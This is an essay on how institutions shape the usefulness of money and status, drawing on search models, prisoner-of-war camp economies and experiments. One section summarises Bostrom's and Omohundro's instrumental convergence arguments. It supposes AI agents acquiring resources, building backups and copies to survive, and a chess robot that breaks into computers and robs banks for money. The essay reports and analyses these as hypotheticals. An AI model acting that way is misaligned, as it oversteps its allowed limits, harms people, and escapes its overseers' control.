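# How the general usefulness of money and status depends on social institutions

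## Money, status and the idea of a generally useful resource

Money and social status are useful to people who want very different things. Someone with a twenty-pound note can buy a meal, a bus ride, a second-hand chess set or a bottle of cough medicine, and need not decide which until they pay. On an uninhabited island they could buy nothing with the same note, because there are no shopkeepers there and so no shared practice of handing over goods in return for such notes.

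Status also depends on other people, but it does not always lose its usefulness in the same places as money. When Ernest Shackleton's Antarctic expedition abandoned its ship to the pack ice in 1915, he allowed each man two pounds' weight of personal belongings for the march ahead. The men kept photographs but threw away gold sovereigns, because there was nobody on the ice to buy from. Shackleton's rank worked as well there as it had on board, because the twenty-seven men who recognised it were still with him.

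### Ends, means and general usefulness

A person saving for a house wants the money to buy the house. Philosophers say that the money has instrumental value for this person, meaning that it is worth having because it helps to get something else. What someone wants as an end has final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, separate final value from intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. Moral philosophers traditionally treated the two as the same. But if a collector prizes a coin for its own sake because of who once owned it, the coin's final value is not intrinsic, since its past owners are not part of the coin.

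Money is the standard example of instrumental value. The philosopher Solomon (2010), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, remarks that money would not be valuable if people could not use it to buy what they really want. This is nearly right, but a miser may love coins as an end and can go on loving them on the island. The coins would no longer help the miser achieve other ends there, and that is the loss that matters here.

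General usefulness is the degree to which a resource helps an agent across many different possible goals. One way to judge it is to hold the circumstances fixed and check, for each goal on a long list, whether having more of the resource would make success more likely. Money helps with a great many goals, at least in a modern city, while a bassoon reed helps almost nobody but bassoonists. But general usefulness depends on the circumstances as well as the resource, so it can change even when the resource and the list of goals stay the same.

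How useful money and status are depends mostly on institutions. The economic historian Douglass North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines these as "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". His definition includes customs, taboos and codes of conduct as well as constitutions, laws and property rights. An institution is thus a set of rules, enforced or customary, that people expect one another to follow, as they do in a queue. North adds that institutions, together with ordinary economic limits such as scarcity, determine the choices open to a person, so the same amount of money can give someone many choices under one set of rules and few under another.

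An agent's institutional setting is the combination of institutions in which it acts. This includes the agent's own legal standing, meaning whether it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A child and her mother in the same shop can therefore be in different institutional settings because their legal standing differs.

### What money and status are

Economists usually define money by what it does. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England, give three traditional functions. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept because they plan to swap it for something else. It is a store of value, which people expect to be worth roughly as much later as it is now. It is also a unit of account, in which shops and contracts state prices. In some Second World War prisoner-of-war camps, cigarettes served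 as the medium of exchange, and even non-smokers accepted them in trade.

The functions of money support one another, but something can serve one without serving another. A house stores value well but is impractical for everyday purchases. In Germany, something that cost one mark in 1918 cost more than 300 billion marks in 1923. Once the mark no longer stored value, some Germans began to buy and sell in other currencies, so it was also losing its role as a medium of exchange.

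Money is generally useful mainly because people can exchange it for other things. Its fungibility, meaning that any unit can replace any other, makes exchange easier. A pound earned by selling fish pays for a violin lesson as well as an inherited pound does, so people can save money without yet knowing what they will spend it on. Few stores of goods allow this; a winter's supply of firewood, for example, is useful mostly for heating.

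Some kinds of money are useful even without a trading partner. Commodity money consists of something that people also want to use, such as silver or cigarettes, so a castaway could still smoke the cigarettes. Fiat money has no use apart from payment, and its issuer does not promise to redeem it for anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018), fiat money has been the dominant kind worldwide since 1971, when the United States stopped converting dollars into gold. Most money today has no physical form, so a castaway could not even burn it as fuel. McLeay and colleagues put bank deposits at 97 per cent of the money that the British public held at the end of 2013.

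McLeay and colleagues write that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, "has no need for money", because he eats what he gathers and hunts. In Defoe's novel, Crusoe finds about thirty-six pounds in coin aboard the wreck and says that a single knife is worth the whole heap, but then decides to take the coins with him. This is sensible if he has some chance of rescue, because money that is useless on the island may be useful elsewhere. The value of money to an agent therefore depends on the settings the agent expects to reach as well as on the present one.

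Philosophers disagree about how a piece of paper becomes money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, John Searle describes a status function as one that an object or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it does. A banknote works as payment only if people accept it as payment, whereas a beaver dam holds back water whatever anyone believes. On Searle's account, the process begins with a declaration, which becomes a standing rule once others recognise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a view it credits to Guala and Hindriks, on which money needs no declaration but arises because it solves a problem of trade and lasts because it continues to solve it. The two accounts would differ on whether a currency that a government proclaims but shopkeepers refuse is money. On both, however, a banknote is useful only because of what other people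 are prepared to do.

Searle's "status" is broader than social rank, though the two overlap. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books pairs money with the presidency, which a person holds because people respect that person as president. Status in the narrower sense is a person's rank in the eyes of a group, which affects how its members treat that person. It brings deference, invitations, the benefit of the doubt and sometimes obedience, all of which come from other people.

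Status is distinct from whatever earned it. A famous surgeon who moves to a country where nobody has heard of her loses the deference she received but keeps her skill. Similarly, a silver coin can still be melted down for its metal in a place that does not accept it as money. In both cases something useful remains, but it differs from what people valued before and usually has fewer uses.

### The claim that agents converge

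Much of the interest in generally useful resources comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could go with almost any final goal. An artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or about calculating digits of pi. Bostrom argues that we can still predict some of what such an agent would pursue without knowing its final goal. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance that the agent's goal comes about "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

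The definition requires a resource to be useful across a range of goals and a range of situations, and the second requirement is easy to overlook. A token that helped every agent with every goal, but only in one town on market days, would not meet the definition because it would be useful in too few situations. Money clearly helps with a wide range of goals, but whether it helps in a wide range of situations depends on which situations are counted. It does if they are present-day countries and the agent is a human adult. It is much less widely useful if they also include empty planets, camps on the ice, and societies that will not trade with the agent. Bostrom gives no rule for choosing the situations, and later researchers who have turned parts of the thesis into theorems about idealised agents have had to make their own choices.

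He recognizes that the situation matters, noting that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. He is more explicit about technology. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms made cloth more efficiently and made the weavers' skills obsolete. He concludes that better technology can count as a convergent goal only if we think of it as "embedded in a particular social context" and weigh its costs and benefits by the final values of particular agents.

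Bostrom begins his discussion of resources with human beings, who gather far more than they need to meet their biological needs. They do this partly for comfort and convenience. He attributes a great deal of the rest to social motives, as people accumulate and display wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Perhaps less often, they want wealth for altruistic projects or for expensive aims that don't involve other people.

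Although much accumulation is about other people, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (an agent that far exceeds human beings at reasoning) could want far more than the hardware to run its own mind and a virtual world, even if it had no social rivals. First, the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter, energy, space and time to almost any purpose. It could run its mind faster and for longer, create further lives, or build backups and defences. Second, gathering more resources could take little extra effort. An agent that can build one spacecraft able to copy itself gets an expanding wave of them from that initial effort, so distant resources are worth collecting even when each addition brings little benefit. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to guard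 that planet and to compute better plans for it. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources, if they took no effort to obtain, to keep checking that there were 32.

Bostrom cautions that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without the necessary technology, and that an agent may have nowhere to expand if its competitors have already claimed everything. He also acknowledges that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

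The passage begins with wealth and status among humans, then turns to matter, energy and space when it discusses a solitary superintelligence. This change is reasonable, because an agent with nobody to trade with or impress has no use for money or status. But it means the argument supports convergence on physical resources, given good enough technology, without showing that agents would also converge on money and status.

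### The chess robot's money

Money does appear in the writing of the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose work on the subject Bostrom credits as pioneering. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore develops the subgoals of getting more of each. Since nothing in its goal counts against crime, these subgoals give it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

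The robot's goal doesn't mention money, and the robot comes to want it only after learning what money can do for its chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states the general principle as a conditional with two parts: if the goal is good chess, and if more resources help with playing better chess, then one should try to get more resources. The second part holds for computing power almost anywhere the robot can plug in the hardware, since a faster search looks further ahead whether or not anybody approves. It holds for money only if somebody writes and sells chess books, and if tutors will take payment from a robot. On Crusoe's island, the robot could use processors and a solar panel, but banknotes would be useless to it.

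Other examples in the same essay also depend on institutions. Omohundro suggests that a system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, which presupposes a market in advertising. He also suggests that a criminal system might agree to rehabilitation to avoid prison, which presupposes a penal system. His list also includes drives that would make sense without any institutions, such as saving energy or spreading copies over a wide area so that no single accident destroys them all.

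So we need to find out which features of an institutional setting make money and status generally useful, and what remains of their usefulness when those features are absent.

Money and status can depend on institutions and still be real and powerful. Copper is cheaper than gold, and would still be cheaper if any one person stopped believing it, although prices exist only because people trade. Someone without money in a city full of food can go hungry. The usefulness of physical resources also depends on conditions. Crude oil was of little use to anyone before people learned what to do with it, which is Bostrom's point about technology. A goal can also be both widely shared and entirely institutional. In a footnote objecting to the word "drive", Bostrom remarks that nobody would say human beings have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but he counts filing taxes as a fairly convergent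 instrumental goal for people in contemporary societies, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

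## Acceptability: money is useful because others will take it

A baker who sells a loaf for a banknote trades food for something inedible. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger argued that it is easy to understand why a person would swap a thing for another that is more useful to them, but harder to understand why a whole nation should part with goods for "little metal disks apparently useless as such".

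The baker takes the note because she expects the miller to take it from her. An object's acceptability is the probability that a seller will take it as payment. A theory of money has to explain how high acceptability must be before a sensible seller would accept the object, and why some objects reach that level.

### The double coincidence of wants

Two people can barter only if each has something the other wants. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this requirement in 1875, and economists still call it the double coincidence of wants. Suppose a baker wants shoes, a shoemaker wants a haircut and a barber wants bread. In any pair, only one wants what the other offers, so no two of them can barter. *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, a primer by Rupert, Schindler and colleagues (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2000), points out that all three could trade at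 once if they met in one place. When people meet in pairs, someone has to accept a thing they do not want, or work in return for a promise.

Menger starts from the fact that some goods are easier to sell than others. He calls a good saleable if its owner can sell it at the going price whenever convenient. A distress sale does not count, since nearly anything will sell at some price. In notes to his discussion, reprinted by the Mises Institute as *Commodities as More or Less Salable* (2012), he suggests a rough measure of saleability, which is the gap between what a hurried buyer must pay and what a hurried seller must accept. The smaller the gap, the more saleable the good usually is.

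A saddler who wants bread may wait a long time for a baker who needs a saddle. He does better to swap it for something many people want, such as salt, even if he already has plenty of salt, because his next trade will be easier. When a few traders prosper this way, their neighbours copy them. Salt then becomes easier to sell because people accept it to trade as well as to eat, which gives more traders a reason to accept it. Eventually, without anyone planning it, everybody accepts one or two goods, in many places the precious metals. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, Menger concludes that money began as a social institution and not a state one, though a state can do a lot to help an existing money gain acceptance.

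A currency similarly emerged from barter among players of the online game Diablo II. *Endogenous Currency Formation in An Online Environment*, an article in The Review of Austrian Economics, uses the records of a message board for trading game items to trace how this happened. The players had grown up with money, so they had less to discover than Menger's traders.

### Strangers who meet in pairs

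Menger does not say how many sellers must already accept an object before another seller benefits from accepting it too. The economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright built models of people searching for trading partners in which this can be calculated. Rupert and colleagues, including Wright, present a simple version.

In the model, a large number of people live forever. Each makes one kind of good, which takes c in effort, and never wants their own. Consuming a good they want gives them utility u, which is greater than c. Goods spoil immediately, so nobody can save them or use them as money. People meet in pairs at random, and when one wants what the other makes, there is a probability y that the other wants what the first makes. A fraction M of the population starts with one unit each of fiat money. Nobody can hold more than one unit, and a person with money cannot produce until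 they have spent it.

These people are strangers and remain so. They part after each meeting, and nobody can look up how anybody else has behaved. (Public records of conduct could do some of money's work, which is why the model leaves them out.)

Let V₁ stand for how well off a person can expect to be from now on with a unit of money, and V₀ for the same without one. People count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, at a rate of r per period, and a period is long enough for a person to meet, on average, one other who makes something they want. If sellers accept money with probability π, the value of holding it satisfies

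rV₁ = (1 − M)π(u + V₀ − V₁).

The left side is the return per period on being a money holder. On the right, the person who makes what the holder wants is free to produce with probability 1 − M, and takes the money with probability π. The holder then enjoys u and goes from having money to having none. For someone without money,

rV₀ = (1 − M)y(u − c) + Mπ(V₁ − V₀ − c).

The first term covers barter, which needs a partner who has no money and wants the good on offer. The second covers sales, in which a seller meets a customer with money, bears the cost c and moves from V₀ to V₁.

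A seller should therefore take money if V₁ − V₀ is greater than c. Subtracting the second equation from the first and collecting terms gives

V₁ − V₀ = [(1 − M)πu + Mπc − (1 − M)y(u − c)] / (r + π),

which exceeds c whenever

π > y + rc / [(1 − M)(u − c)].

The expression includes y because a seller who takes money cannot barter until she has spent it. If one attempt to barter in ten succeeds, attempts to buy with money must succeed at least that often for her to accept it. The rest of the expression compensates her for working now and consuming later. It rises with impatience, the cost of production and the amount of money in circulation, the last because people who hold money have nothing to sell.

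Suppose the discount rate is 0.05, half the population holds money, barter has a one-in-ten chance of working, the enjoyment u is 1 and the cost c is 0.2. The second term is then 0.01 divided by 0.4, or 0.025, and the threshold is 0.125. A seller who expects others to take money more than 12.5 per cent of the time should also take it. If nine people in ten held money, the threshold would be 22.5 per cent.

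An equilibrium is a pattern in which each person's choice is the best reply to everybody else's, and this economy has three. If nobody accepts money, a seller does best to refuse it, because she could never spend it. If everybody accepts it, she does best to accept it too. If sellers accept it exactly 12.5 per cent of the time, each is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so none has a reason to change. This third equilibrium looks fragile, because any small rise in acceptance would give everyone a reason to accept money always, and any small fall would give everyone a reason to stop accepting it.

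| Chance that sellers accept money | Value of having none (V₀) | Value of holding a unit (V₁) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 12.5% | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| 100% | 4.13 | 4.67 | +0.53 |

When everyone accepts money, holding a unit of it rather than none is worth about half the enjoyment of one good. When nobody accepts it, holding it is a handicap. In the model, the holder cannot produce until she has spent the money and cannot throw it away, so she never trades again. Someone without money can at least barter, which brings in an average of 0.04 a period forever, worth 0.8 at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

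The handicap comes from assuming that money holders cannot produce and barter. Rupert and colleagues also work out a version in which they can. In that version, money that nobody accepts is worthless but not a handicap, so the difference is zero. The threshold falls to about 2.8 per cent because a seller who accepts money no longer gives up barter. But the usefulness of money still depends entirely on acceptance.

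Every row of the table has the same people, tastes, goods and tokens. Only the sellers' behavior differs, and each seller's choice is sensible given what the others do. General acceptance also raises the prospects of people who have no money from 0.80 to 4.13, because they can now sell to customers whose goods they do not want. These results depend on the assumption that sellers treat every holder of money alike, which overstates how useful money is to some people. A buyer whom sellers refuse to serve faces an acceptability of zero, even if money works well for everyone else.

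In the model, there is also always another seller to come. If everybody knew the date of the last trade, nobody should accept money on that day, so nobody should accept it the day before, and so on back to the start. *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory* (Duffy, 1998) describes how the economist Kevin McCabe tested this in 1989. McCabe's players could use worthless tickets to buy goods with a cash value, in a game they knew would end after six rounds. They traded many tickets, though somewhat fewer towards the end, and were still doing so after 10 to 20 repetitions of the game. Trade collapsed from the first round only after McCabe had brought the same people back for two more sessions and they had played the game 45 times. The players seem to have based their decisions on whether others had been accepting tickets, and only slowly began to reason back from the end.

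### Cigarettes, Reichsmarks and Bully Marks

A commodity money keeps some value even if sellers stop taking it, because people can still use the commodity itself. Radford (1945), in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp*, shows both the benefit and the drawbacks of this direct use in the officers' camps in Italy and Germany where he was a prisoner.

A camp normally held between 1,200 and 2,500 people, who received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels. Trade began with simple swaps, such as a non-smoker giving a friend his cigarettes for a chocolate ration. Within a month, prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes. Laundrymen charged two cigarettes a garment, a shirt cost about 80, and a good pastel portrait cost 30. Prisoners used Reichsmarks, the official currency outside the camp, only for gambling debts, because the canteen sold few things for them.

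Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and a convenient size, but their main drawback as money was that people smoked them. When deliveries stopped, stocks ran down, prices fell and prisoners went back to barter. Then several hundred thousand cigarettes might arrive within a fortnight, and prices would soar. Prisoners kept the better brands to smoke and paid with the worse ones. When hand-rolled cigarettes began to circulate, sellers examined each one and rejected thin ones or demanded extra.

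The floor under the value of cigarettes held even when the monetary system collapsed. Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945, and prisoners almost gave food away to get something to smoke, though food was scarce too. A non-smoker benefited from this floor only because others smoked. In a camp without smokers, he would have had no more use for a cigarette than for a Reichsmark. Commodity money thus depends less on convention than fiat money does, but an agent with no use for the commodity still needs other people who want it.

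The prisoners also tried paper money. Around D-Day, when food was plentiful, the camp's restaurant and shop issued a note called the Bully Mark, fully backed by stocks of food. It was at first worth one cigarette, and for a short time looked likely to replace cigarettes as currency. In August the supplies of parcels and cigarettes halved, and prisoners no longer wanted to exchange valuable food for notes that would buy them snacks and tea. The note fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then further, until nobody outside the restaurant would take it. It was not fiat money, since it gave holders a claim on food, and all of them eventually received full payment in cups of coffee or prunes. But few prisoners wanted what the restaurant offered after supplies halved, so the backing did little to make the note acceptable.

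*The Implausibility of the Barter Narrative & Credit Money in Ancient Babylon*, an article in a student journal, objects that these prisoners already knew what money was, so their camps cannot show how money first arose. The objection is fair, and the camps are better evidence for a smaller claim, that people who know about money can settle on a currency within weeks without anyone issuing it. The official shop, which accepted only cigarettes as payment, came later.

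### Duffy and Ochs's experiment

Kiyotaki and Wright's first model, from 1989, has three goods that people can store, one or more of which may become money. The goods are called light, medium and heavy here, in order of how much they cost to store. People who want the light good make the medium one, people who want the medium good make the heavy one, and people who want the heavy good make the light one. As with the baker, the shoemaker and the barber, no two people make what the other wants, so somebody has to accept a good that they plan to trade away.

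*Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Ochs and Duffy, 1999) describes experiments in which paid volunteers played this out. Each session had 18 to 30 players and lasted about 100 rounds. In each round the experimenters paired the players at random and showed them their partner's type and good. The two could then swap goods or keep their own. *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) gives the figures for one of the two settings. Players earned 100 points for consuming the good they wanted and lost 1, 4 or 9 points a round for storing the light, medium or heavy good. The game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after every round, which gave players a reason to prefer points now to points later. More points meant a better chance of winning $10.

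According to the model, players who make the heavy good and want the medium one should swap heavy for light whenever they can. The light good costs less to store, and the players who make the medium good want it. Players proposed this swap 97 per cent of the time in one setting and 93 per cent in the other.

Players who make the medium good and want the light one have a harder decision, which is whether to take the heavy good. It takes more points to store, but the makers of the light good want it. When consumption is worth 100 points, a player who holds the heavy good loses an extra 5 points a round, but the better prospects of trade are worth about 12 in equilibrium, so the model predicts that players will always take it. In the other setting, consumption was worth less, and the model predicts that they will never take it. Players offered to take it 36 per cent of the time in the first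 setting and 30 per cent in the second, and the difference was not significant. An earlier experiment by Paul Brown, in a setting where the model predicts that players will make both trades, had found similar rates, 99 per cent for the easy trade and 31 per cent for the hard one.

This fits poorly with the idea that people take an object because others will. The trade that nearly everyone made also cut their storage costs, so they could have made it without considering who would want the light good next. The heavy good tests acceptability by itself, and most players turned it down. Ochs and Duffy conclude that players mainly went by what had worked for them before. Some did learn to take the heavy good. In five sessions that started with the goods spread roughly as the model predicts, the share of offers to take it rose from 23 per cent in the first half to 37 per cent in the second, and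 simulated agents showed a similar reluctance and a similar rise. 100 rounds may have been too few for more players to learn.

A follow-up experiment, reported in *Intrinsically Worthless Objects as Media of Exchange* (Duffy and Ochs, 2002), has the same problem. It added a token that had no use. According to Duffy's earlier account, players accepted the token between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, but in at least one version it cost nothing to store, so it was attractive even to a player who never thought about spending it. Many players were unwilling to spend it on goods that cost more to store.

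Camera and Casari (2014) ran a cleaner test in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*. Their players sometimes needed help and sometimes could help an anonymous partner, which left the helper worse off. Without tokens, strangers did not build up a practice of helping each other over time. Once the experimenters introduced worthless tokens, players began to sell help for them. A player had little reason to accept a token for help except the expectation that somebody else would take it later.

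### Why acceptance and not refusal?

In the search model, a worthless object can be money, but everybody may also refuse it. Duffy criticizes Kiyotaki and Wright for describing the equilibria of their 1989 model without describing how people would reach one, and the same criticism applies to the simpler model with fiat money. Because that model allows both acceptance and refusal, it does not explain why people accept banknotes.

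Rupert and colleagues' equations give part of an answer, because they include a direct benefit from holding money each period, such as the pleasure someone might get from wearing a gold ring. With the numbers used above, a benefit of more than 0.05 a period rules out an equilibrium in which everybody refuses money. At 0.05, a seller who could never spend the ring would still enjoy that benefit for ever, which is worth 1 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. This equals the 0.8 of barter she gives up plus the 0.2 she loses by producing. If the benefit is greater than 0.09, people may prefer to keep the ring and never spend it. Between 0.05 and 0.09, the only equilibrium is the one in which everybody accepts money.

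This explanation fits Menger's account, in which money starts out as something people already want. It fits cigarettes less well, since a smoker gets the benefit by destroying the money. It cannot account for banknotes, which give their holders no such benefit. The most likely explanation for banknotes is historical. If sellers have long accepted an object because it was useful or redeemable, they can keep accepting it after that reason has gone because each expects the next seller to accept it too, as happened with the dollar after 1971. In the worked example, a seller would do better to refuse only if expected acceptance fell from 100 per cent to below 12.5 per cent.

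Kiyotaki (1992), in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange*, therefore holds that social convention matters more than an object's characteristics, except that people will not accept something especially costly to hold. This exception may be narrow, because with the same numbers as before, money could still circulate at a storage cost of up to 0.35 a period, which is more than it costs to produce a good.

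Laboratory groups seem to lean towards accepting tokens as money. Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior*, used a version of the 1989 model that has equilibria with and without fiat money, and paid players nothing for tokens left over at the end. Players still showed a clear tendency to accept the tokens, though less often when the experimenters confiscated some at random. In an experiment by Duffy and Puzzello (2013), players could either trade for tokens or give goods away in the hope of later gifts. They settled on tokens, although some of the gift arrangements would have served everyone at least as well. But Jiang, Norman and colleagues, in *Is Money Essential?*, found that fiat currency raised output and welfare only in settings where an equilibrium with money exists.

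Whether money helps a group also depends on when it is introduced. Duffy and Puzzello, in *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, found that worthless tokens left people better off if the group had them from the start. When the experimenters introduced tokens by surprise, after a group had been trading without them for some time, welfare did not improve. Presumably the players were by then used to trading without tokens and had no particular reason to expect anyone else to change.

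## Records of past conduct: when money is not needed

Traders in Kiyotaki and Wright's model never learn how anyone else has behaved, but families and neighbours usually do. This is why Wallace, in *The mechanism design approach to monetary theory*, regards the lack of a double coincidence of wants as an incomplete explanation of money. Two members of a family, a small kibbutz or a small Amish community often don't want each other's goods at the same moment, but they can still help each other without paying because each will remember what the other has done. Money seems to matter between people who are strangers in some sense, and Wallace credits the economist Joseph Ostroy with suggesting that it substitutes for knowing what they have done before.

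### How a record replaces a token

ISET's *The Store of Value* (2011), a blog post from an economics school in the Republic of Georgia, uses an example to explain an idea of the economist Narayana Kocherlakota. John has apples and wants bananas, Mary has oranges and wants apples, and Paul has bananas and wants oranges, so no two of them can barter. With money, Mary buys John's apples, John spends the money on Paul's bananas, and Paul can spend it on Mary's oranges. Without money, John can give Mary the apples. Paul, who knows about this gift, then gives John bananas, which entitles Paul to a gift of oranges from Mary. If John had kept his apples, Paul would have kept his bananas. Everyone ends up with the same fruit as they would with money. Money lets John prove that he has done something for somebody, but he doesn't need proof if Paul already knows.

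Kocherlakota proved a general version of this in *Money is Memory* (1996), which the Journal of Economic Theory published in 1998. Money here means a fixed supply of fiat money. Memory means a person's knowledge of the full history of everyone they have dealt with, those people's earlier partners, and so on. An allocation specifies who produces and consumes what, and it is feasible if people would go along with it without being forced. Kocherlakota proves that any allocation that is feasible with money is also feasible with memory. The converse holds in some economies but not others, so he calls money a primitive form of memory.

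The theorem assumes that nobody can make a binding promise. Jiang and colleagues explain that if people could, they would all agree at the start to produce whenever asked, and would need neither money nor records. The theorem also covers only fiat money, since a record of favours cannot replace a cigarette for someone who wants to smoke it.

*Money Is Memory* (Dentler, 2026), a set of lecture notes, works through the proof for a search model in which half the people start with a token. The proof replaces the tokens with labels, "good" for people who had a token and "bad" for everyone else. When a bad person meets a good one and can make what that person wants, the bad person makes it and the two swap labels. Anyone with the full record can work out the labels, because they depend only on who has given what to whom. A good label is worth exactly as much as a token was, so people are willing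 to produce goods for it whenever they would have done so for a token.

With a full record, people can also follow a more generous rule, which is to produce for anyone who wants their good as long as nobody has ever refused. In Dentler's example, consuming a good gives a benefit of 1, producing one takes away 0.2, and people value the next period at a fraction β of the present one. Trade with money requires β to be at least 0.6, but the generous rule works from about 0.43. At 0.7, both are possible, and a person's expected lifetime value under the generous rule is 0.89. With money, it is 0.41 for someone with a token and 0.03 for someone without one.

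Part of this gap comes from the model's simplifying assumption that nobody can hold more than one token. The generous rule also relies on the threat that a single refusal will end all trade forever. Wallace objects that this would be a poor way to run an economy in which people sometimes make mistakes. But a full record would still distinguish someone who has had no chance to help anybody from someone who has refused, while money would not, because neither person has any.

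Araujo and Camargo (2009), in *Money versus Memory II*, find that if people are patient and expect to need help often enough, they can reach the best possible outcome by looking only at what their current partner did in the previous period. The arrangement is delicate, since everyone who is asked to help must be exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. The record also has to include whether the partner had an opportunity to help. If it lists only the help people gave, tokens can work better.

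### Ignorance and distrust

On this theory, money is useful because people cannot rely on each other's promises and do not know enough about each other's past. A community that overcame either problem could do without money, whatever its members wanted. Wallace expects better monitoring to be one route to an economy without cash. He adds that the argument shows only that imperfect knowledge is necessary for money to achieve anything, and leaves open what would be sufficient.

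Most communities know only some of what their members have done. Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996), in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, model this with a public record that has a fixed probability of being updated each period. If the record is updated every period, money is unnecessary. If it is never updated, nobody can give credit, because nobody will ever find out who failed to repay. Between these extremes, the best arrangement generally includes both money and credit.

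This fits Dentler's observations that cash is popular where people cannot keep records or would rather not, as in crime and tax evasion, and that many parents now pay for child care that extended families once shared. He also describes a blockchain, a public list of transactions that its users maintain together, as a partial version of Kocherlakota's record. One reason it is partial is that it lists only the payments people made, so it does not distinguish someone who refused to help from someone who was never asked.

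### When it helps to know less

Kocherlakota's theorem does not cover some economies in which money does better than a perfect record. Jiang and colleagues describe a simple one with three people and two meetings. The first person has a token and wants a good from the second, who can then offer the token to the third for another good. Making a good takes effort c, and receiving one brings benefit u. The third person can never spend the token, so if everyone knows the order of the meetings, the third should refuse it, and so should the second. If the second and third people cannot tell which of them they are, each has an even chance of being able to spend the token, so accepting it is worthwhile when u is more than twice c. A perfect record would reveal the order of the meetings, and trade would stop.

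Jiang and colleagues tested this with u = 3 and c = 1. Players who did not know their position produced in 52 per cent of meetings, compared with 35 per cent when everyone knew. Without tokens, players who did not know their position produced in 28 per cent of meetings.

Knowledge of the past can also give people a reason to earn a bad reputation. *A Note on 'Money Is Memory'* (Awaya and Fukai, 2015) gives an example in which a woman deals with a new partner each day. He produces something for her in the daytime, with or without her help, and she produces something for him at night. A few people in her position are stubborn and never help with the daytime work, and partners cannot tell by looking who is stubborn. If partners know her full history, she gains by refusing to help on the first day even if she is not stubborn. Later partners will conclude that she is, and will do all the daytime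 work themselves because what she makes at night is still worth having. If partners know only whether she has a token, she helps, because she starts the next day with the token either way and so gains nothing by refusing.

In both examples, people benefit from knowing less, and money lets them trade anyway. Neither example shows that money would help people who already have a full record. Awaya and Fukai point out that if the woman's partners had both the record and the token, she would still refuse.

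### Tokens and records in the laboratory

A theorem about feasible allocations leaves open whether people would reach them in practice. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, recruited 456 subjects at two American universities to compare tokens with records. The subjects played in groups of eight strangers. In each round, four players were each randomly paired with one of the other four and decided whether to help that partner. The two halves of the group swapped roles after every round. Helping gave the partner 20 points and the helper none, while refusing gave the partner 4 and the refuser 6. A game lasted at least 20 rounds, then had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each further round. Each session had five games, and no two players could meet in more than one of them.

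Some groups had neither tokens nor records. In others, the four players who would need help first each received a worthless token, which they could hand over in return for help. In groups with records, a computer kept a balance for each player, adding one when the player gave help and subtracting one when the player received it. Players could see whether a partner had any tokens or a positive balance, but not the number of tokens or the size of the balance.

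A group with records could therefore copy what a group with tokens did. Its members could do this by helping only when their partner's balance was positive and their own was zero or below. In theory, every kind of group could also have sustained full cooperation without looking at tokens or balances, because after each round everyone learned whether all four pairs had done the same thing. They could all have helped until somebody refused, and then stopped helping.

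| What the group had | Help given in the last game, new players | Help given in the last game, experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 29% |
| Records | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens and records | 62% | 86% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |

The experienced players had taken part in the same version before. Their figures are less certain because each comes from a single session of 24 people. But the order is the same in both columns, and the gap between tokens and records was statistically significant for new players.

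Bigoni and colleagues doubt that the players were simply applying habits from everyday shopping. The instructions called the tokens "tickets" and did not mention money or trade, and in the first game, groups with tokens cooperated less than groups with neither. This is reasonable evidence that the players had to work out how to use the tokens, though a lifetime of using money may have helped them do so faster.

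Tokens did better because their supply was fixed. A player who refused to help left the meeting without a token and could not pay for help in the next round. Helping a player without a token earned nothing, and players refused such partners 72 per cent of the time. With records, players who never helped could keep receiving help and run up a debt. Others still had a reason to help them, because helping anyone raised the helper's own balance. If everyone had taken turns, all balances would have been zero or one. In the groups with tokens, 94 per cent of players held none or one, but in the groups with records only 39 per cent of balances were zero or one. Players who rarely helped earned the most in the groups with records and the least in the groups with tokens.

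To check this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues ran two sessions in which players without a token could create one whenever they liked. Cooperation was lower than it was with records.

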